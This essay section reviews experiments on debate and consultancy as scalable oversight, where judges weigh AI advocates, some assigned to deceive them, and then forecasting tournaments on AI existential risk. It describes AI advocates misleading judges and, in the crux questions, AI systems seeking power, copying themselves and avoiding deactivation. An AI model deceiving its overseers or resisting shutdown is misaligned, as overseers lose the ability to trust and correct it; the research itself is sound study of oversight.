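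Consultancy is the experimental setup closest to a lone persuasive essay, though they match only roughly. The judge can question the consultant, an advantage that an essay's readers lack. But the consultant, unlike an essayist, is randomly assigned a position to defend.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers answered questions about stories they could consult for 90 seconds. Quotations chosen by the advocates made the workers more accurate, but adding the advocates' arguments did not improve accuracy further. On about half the questions, for example, accuracy was 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotations and 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments.

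The two arguments in that experiment didn't include rebuttals, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. That didn't help either. When the researchers gave judges a strong incentive to abstain unless they were sure, the arguments neither helped nor hurt.

Two later teams got better results by hiding the story completely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their advocates from New York University's debate team and let the judge continue each debate for as long as seemed useful. They also tried GPT-4 as an advocate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only AI advocates and made them more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each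 argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing.

| Experiment | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as advocate | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
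| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the experiment in the first row, judges could look at the story for a few minutes and had the quotations even without an advocate. Michael and colleagues think this is one reason the arguments didn't improve accuracy there. Another is that advocates who face at most one reply risk less by lying.

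Khan and colleagues' human judges were 60 percent accurate with no advocate and 78 percent accurate with one, even though that advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. This was probably because even a dishonest advocate had to quote from the story to be believed. Adding a second advocate raised accuracy to 88 percent. In the earlier experiment, adding a second human advocate raised accuracy from 74 to 84 percent, but that result is less certain (p = 0.04).

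### Skilled advocates with no opponent

Judges did no better when GPT-4 debated than when it acted as a consultant, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. In consultancy, they were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were better at deceiving judges, and fooled them 40 percent of the time when arguing for the wrong answer.

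Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly by comparing advocates of varying persuasiveness before AI judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because skill helped the correct side more than the incorrect one, but they became less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. If the same is true of essays, a reader needs a reply more when the essay is well written.

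The judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment suggest why. In 52 percent of the consultancies they judged wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong reason to supply it, as the theory of competing advocates predicts. Judges got debates wrong for other reasons, such as the honest debater overlooking useful evidence (46 percent of the wrongly judged debates) or the judge stopping after one round (25 percent).

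Lone advocates also hurt judges' calibration more than is apparent from the percentages of right answers. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who answers 50 percent at the start and stops there scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between humans and −1.24 after consultancies with a lone human advocate. With the penalty for extra rounds included, judges in those consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50 percent at the start.

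Judges can be right most of the time and still score this badly. A judge who always assigns 95 percent probability to their chosen answer, and is right 74 percent of the time, averages −1.18 before any deduction for extra rounds, because each mistake at that confidence loses more than four points.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI consultant that argued for the answer it would have given itself. This may be a fairer comparison for essayists than consultants who have to defend things they don't believe. The judges were also AI models, mostly weaker ones, and the questions came from nine collections that included mathematics, science and picture puzzles. The consultants' own answers were right for 71 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the type of question.

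Judges were about equally convinced whether the sincere consultant was right or wrong, so their accuracy roughly matched the consultant's. If an advocate is right 84 percent of the time and the judge always agrees, the judge is also right 84 percent of the time but catches none of the advocate's mistakes. Readers who believe every sincere essay about AI risk are in the same position, except that they don't know how often the essayists are right. When Kenton and colleagues gave the sincere advocate an opponent, judges caught its mistakes much more often, though they also doubted it a little more when it was right.

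### Judges with opinions of their own

People don't have strong views about an obscure science-fiction story the way many do about AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims, sometimes after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and sometimes after talking to a single copy.

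Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream beliefs. Sceptics also did better with debate, by 4.7 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The average for consultancy stayed flat, but judges often changed their minds in both directions. A consultant arguing for the truth won over a judge who started out wrong 75 percent of the time, while one arguing for the falsehood won over a judge who started out right 51 percent of the time. A judge who initially disagreed was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to be won over when the consultant was right as when the consultant was wrong. By Bayes' rule, a person who gave the consultant's claim even odds should go no higher than 60 percent after noticing that they had been won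 over. That fits dkl9's view that a clever arguer's case is weak evidence but not worthless.

Judges were also less well calibrated after consultancy, with an average Brier score of 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate. If their confidence ratings can be read as probabilities, judges who had talked to a lone advocate did worse on average than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent.

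*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results with human judges. The study divided 507 people among five conditions and asked them about little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier experiments, and there was no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who questioned a consultant.

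This supports debate, but less firmly than the title suggests. The debate group began below 50 percent, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half the participants held a false general belief about the subject. If a confusing debate had led people to answer at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent anyway. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 53 of whom finished with the right answer. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, they would have done at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6 and 48.8 percent, is also small enough that it might be due to chance.

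People did better when Carro and colleagues combined several judgements. A vote among people who had read the same debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, was 65.3 percent accurate. Letting them discuss the debate first did not help. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. AI judges benefited less reliably than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

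### How much the reply adds

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a second side and the two sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the rebuttals are probably the reason.

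Several experiments found little value in long exchanges. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant loss, and Khan and colleagues' human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used an arrangement closer to an essay and a review. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second model, free to agree or disagree, commented on the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

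The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and seldom became more suspicious of correct ones. Removing all later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests that one good independent critique of an essay is worth seeking out for a busy official, and that the author's reply may matter less. But Michael and colleagues' judges sometimes went wrong by stopping early, so this may not hold when the advocates are skilled people.

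In the two combinations where the critic failed to help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's comments as testimony instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it seems reasonable that human readers also need a critic with better judgment than their own and need to check the critic's claims. For example, someone learns little from a critique of *AI 2027* if they conclude only that experts disagree.

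### Disputes without an answer key

Nearly everything that helped judges in these experiments depended on evidence they could trust. Khan and colleagues ran some debates in which AI judges saw only quotations and others in which they saw only arguments. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because prose gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. There are no records of the 2030s to quote from, so even an honest writer about the future has to ask readers to accept a narrative they can't check.

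Judges' confidence may also be less informative without certified quotations. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 94 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident after a debate. Carro and colleagues' judges, who had no such quotations, were right 74 percent of the time at the same level of confidence. The people and questions also differed between the studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the quotations alone.

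Hiding the text also gives debate an advantage it may lack in real disputes. When Kenton and colleagues' AI judges could see everything the advocates could, debate helped them only slightly or not at all compared with answering alone. When there was an article to read, judges who read it did better than judges who heard advocates discuss it, however many there were. The results on COVID-19 and little-known technologies are more encouraging, since people improved without a hidden story, but one side could still support its answers to those questions with established facts.

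Some knowledge is also hard to argue for. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns learned from many examples, which an expert may be unable to justify in a few paragraphs. Good forecasting probably relies a lot on both. An advocate with a vivid mechanism for catastrophe, or a neat reason why it can't happen, could therefore win a debate against someone whose better estimate comes from long experience of how technologies develop.

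Public disputes are also less fair than laboratory ones. Researchers usually have the same model argue both sides, give each side the same number of words and make sure the judge reads both. Michael and colleagues list the old complaints that richer parties in court can afford better advocates and more evidence, and these apply to think tanks and technology companies too. Disputes about AI also rarely have just two possible answers, so both advocates may be wrong.

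The experiments are most relevant to the parts of an essay that readers can check. Much writing about AI risk relies on claims about what a model did in a test, what a survey found or what a company promised. A critic can quote the original source, and a reader can look it up. Debate could plausibly correct such claims about as well as it corrected claims about COVID-19. The experiments offer much less reason to expect debate to improve a reader's estimate of the probability of extinction.

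### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 four researchers debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila and the MIT professor Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

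The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the first vote as 67 percent for the resolution and 33 percent against. The Munk Debates results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, records a swing of 3 points against the resolution and lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners, because under the Munk rules the side that gains votes wins. The blog Global Nerdy put their gain at 4 points. By either figure, nearly two thirds of the audience still supported the resolution after the debate.

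Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is a net swing, which would be the same if 20 percent had moved one way and 17 percent the other. The vote was also a poor measure of belief. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 percent and someone who thinks it is 90 percent could both reasonably agree that AI "poses an existential threat", so a listener who went from 90 percent to 2 percent during the evening might have voted the same way twice.

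The vote also could not show which side had the better case, because nobody knew the right answer. It may not show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive either. Bengio and Tegmark started with more supporters, so if 9 percent of each camp had switched sides at random, they would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3.

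## Forecasting tournaments and joint studies by opponents

The audience at the Munk Debate had one evening to think and could only vote yes or no. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a four-month tournament for people with opposing views of AI risk. It asked them for probabilities and paid them to persuade one another. A year later it asked a smaller group to work out why its members disagreed. The tournament's written rationales were something like short persuasive essays, while the later studies produced something closer to maps of an argument. The participants both wrote and read this material, and spent far longer on it than ordinary readers would.

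### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, and experts on AI and other existential risks. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers designed the four stages to reward accurate predictions and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding rationales for persuasiveness alone would have encouraged participants to filter their evidence.

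Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also paid people for predicting what other participants would predict. It is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. That is weak evidence that the risks are low, because the group may be wrong, and correctly predicting its errors does not bring someone closer to the truth.

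The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

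In theory this is surprising. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior and reason by Bayes' rule can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. Real people don't share a prior, but one would still expect their forecasts to move somewhat after four months. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would soon embarrass them. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding also has an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it is very powerful would forecast the same way.

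Some participants blamed the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, one said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team-mates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted calls to examine assumptions, and doubted that comment threads were enough for this. A commenter also noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusual. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

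The size of the estimates is also open to doubt. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the two groups.

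### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that had been the subject of a well-known bet from 2021.

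| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. Both groups did worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25.

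The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better forecasts about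 AI may reflect greater knowledge of AI or just a general inclination to expect change.

Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain that didn't require participants to change their minds after months of failing to persuade one another.

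Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with views about long-run risk. People in the most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than people in the least accurate quarter. Scoring near-term questions was supposed to be the most direct substitute for scoring extinction forecasts, but so far it barely helps in choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The lack of correlation also counts against the popular shortcuts of trusting the superforecasters on extinction because of their record, or trusting the experts because they were less wrong about AI benchmarks. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

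### Eight weeks between opponents

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides disagreed because they had hardly engaged with each other, or because the superforecasters hadn't met anyone who could make the case for AI risk properly. FRI tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would change their views. Twenty-two people worked on it through April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

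Eleven participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, the British government and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

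The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Even that overstates what the discussion achieved. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned anything like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected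 a typing error. The project had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, so nobody can tell how much of the change it caused.

### Which answers would change a mind

The participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, events whose occurrence by 2030 might change someone's estimate of the risk. The organizers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions, estimating how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four others, some of which were more detailed versions of the quick questions.

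Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. This depends on how much each possible answer would change the person's belief and how likely that answer is. A question about a startling event that will almost certainly not happen has little value, because the person expects to learn only that it didn't happen.

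They give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and has found a good crux. This person gives the crux a 20 percent chance of occurring. If it occurs, their estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The present estimate has to be the average of the two:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If the probability-weighted average of a person's possible future forecasts differed from their current forecast, they would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. This limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large increase. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to forecasting 1 percent or more in 2030, because that alone would bring the average above 0.1 percent.

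To calculate the value of the answer, let the uncertainty in a probability p be

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50 percent. It is also the penalty that a person who believes p expects under the kind of logarithmic score used in some of the debate experiments. The value of information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0.811 at 25 percent, 0.335 at 6.2 percent and 0.878 at 29.7 percent. The average uncertainty after the answer is 0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 = 0.769, so the answer reduces uncertainty by 0.042, about 5 percent of the original 0.811.

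The figure is this low because most of the time the person ends up at 29.7 percent, still with little idea whether a catastrophe is coming, even though the question would move them by 7.5 percentage points on average. Only an oracle who could say what happens by 2100 would remove all the uncertainty. The best question in the study was worth 5.3 percent as much as the oracle's answer for the median concerned participant, and 9.5 percent as much for the median sceptic.

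Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics most wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5 percent or more by 2030. The concerned group most wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all if the researchers did so. Giving this weight to one's peers may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. It also means that an essay may persuade few readers directly and still have a large effect if it persuades the people they trust.

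Apart from these questions, the sceptics mainly wanted evidence of physical danger, such as new technologies able to kill everyone or an AI system that its developers had to disable because it was seeking power. The concerned group cared more about war between major powers and progress on alignment. They saw a 5 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had considered it carefully thought should work. If that happened, their median estimate of the risk would fall to 2 percent. The sceptics thought such a solution equally likely, but it wouldn't change their median estimate.

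Several questions on popular subjects of essays about AI scored zero for the median member of both groups. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4 percent a year until 2030, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the United States would require tests before companies deploy AI systems. Some questions may have scored zero because of their wording. Both groups considered it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation regardless of their final goals, yet a question about four published demonstrations of this scored zero, partly because some participants thought demonstrations would be easy to produce.

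### Which answers would close the gap

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should, on average, bring the two people closer to agreement. It is negative if the answer should increase their disagreement.

The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic (alias Blake) put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant (alias Yael) at 22.9 percent.

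| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the method takes the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds for the crux, which gives a probability of 22 percent. On average, the gap would then shrink to about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35 percent, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

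If testers find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will move closer only if testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Other sceptics would react more than Blake. The sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, but the median sceptic also saw only a 1 percent chance that testers would find these abilities.

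Good shared cruxes are rare for a mathematical reason. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, learning the answer can't bring them closer on average, because each person's current estimate on the main question is the average of the estimates they might hold later. For a crux to close the gap, they have to disagree about its probability but roughly agree on what it would mean. Ana and Ben meet both conditions because they disagree only about whether advanced AI will be goal-directed, so learning the answer would eliminate their disagreement. Blake and Yael disagree much more about whether the testers' findings matter than about what the testers will find.

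The question about the five alignment researchers, the concerned group's favourite, was the worst for producing agreement. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30 percent and gave a 20 percent chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley's estimate would fall to 15 percent; otherwise it would rise to about 34 percent. Claire put the risk at 0.0000001 percent, would not change that estimate in either case, and gave a 1 percent chance that the researchers would halve theirs. Combining Riley's and Claire's odds puts that chance at just under 5 percent. Riley will therefore probably become more worried, and the expected gap between their estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

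All these results concern one question at a time. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so the 5 percent figure doesn't mean that 20 such questions would close the gap. More questions also wouldn't solve the problem that participants can interpret the same question differently. When asked to imagine an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures something that meets the definition on a technicality, so each gives a sensible forecast about a different event.

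### A map without convergence

The collaboration mostly failed to bring people closer to agreement, but it produced a much better account of where they differed, which is the outcome to expect from a good exploratory map.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed the same arguments for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could also explain the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is a difficult technical problem, that competition discourages caution, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented. Both sides knew the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares over which outcome is conjunctive, meaning that it requires many things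 to happen. Sceptics saw extinction as the result of many steps, while one concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive".

The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched the originals. A stricter test would have mixed the two together and asked members of each group to pick out the ones their opponents had written. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people may be able to repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, it is hard to argue that these people disagreed because they had never heard the other side's case.

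The forecasts also ruled out some explanations of the dispute. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

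The two groups differed much less when the question covered a longer period and a broader definition of disaster. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable by a stated measure. Much of the disagreement about extinction this century is therefore about timing and severity. But the million-year definition of collapse wasn't the main cause of the gap. When the question was whether more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was still 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

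The two groups' forecasts reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. Essays about superintelligence can hardly avoid such arguments, which makes it much harder for them to persuade sceptics. Personality may matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project mentions that the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which might be a sign of greater conscientiousness.

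A map like this can be useful to an official even though the participants' estimates did not converge. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. People can therefore support the same precautions without agreeing on the probability, and people whose estimates move closer together might still want different policies.

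Scientists who collaborate with their critics on other subjects also often fail to convert them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of this last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scholars can often test this with an experiment, but the participants in the AI study couldn't run one for a catastrophe in 2100.

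### Finding better questions

The cruxes might have been weak because the questions were poor. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then for further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The result is a tree of conditional probabilities, like Cottier and Shah's argument maps but with a number for how much each branch matters.

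The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, rated these questions, and McCaslin and colleagues compared a selection with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). In the full comparison, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, scored 6.3 percent of the maximum for informativeness, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question.

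The comparison was somewhat unfair to the websites, whose users often choose questions because the events themselves matter, not because of what they imply about extinction. There were also few raters, and they were relatively sceptical about AI risk and valued questions about alignment less than experts did. Even so, writers can learn from the result to ask people what would change their minds before deciding what to put on a map. About 20 percent of the topics raised by the interview questions concerned harm done by AI, compared with 7 percent on the websites. Maps that follow public attention could easily leave out the questions that would change people's minds most. The method is expensive, however, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

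### A panel that answers again

The tournament and the collaboration each recorded opinions over a few months. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public to map what they believe and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's founders started it because of "clashing narratives around AI".

An early mistake showed how easily a number taken from such a map can mislead readers. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. It then reported their average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the most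 common choice. After critics pointed this out, FRI corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

In spring 2026, nine months after its first survey, the panel again estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between them by about half.

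The two groups also gave similar dates for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Both gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. This is a notable change from 2022, when the superforecasters were the more cautious group about AI benchmarks, although the panel now has different members.

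The survey had no persuasion stage, so the simplest explanation for the convergence is that both groups watched AI improve, and the group that had expected less had more to correct. Progress was again faster than they expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

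The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered danger and attached probabilities to contrasting futures, something CFG had decided not to do for its own scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow until 2030 | If it is rapid |
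|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For these experts, the speed of progress is an important crux. Someone who accepts their figures and learns in 2030 that progress was rapid should put the risk this century five times as high as if progress had been slow. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 12 percent for a catastrophe of this kind, without assuming any particular speed. That tournament had different experts, so the figures don't show a trend.

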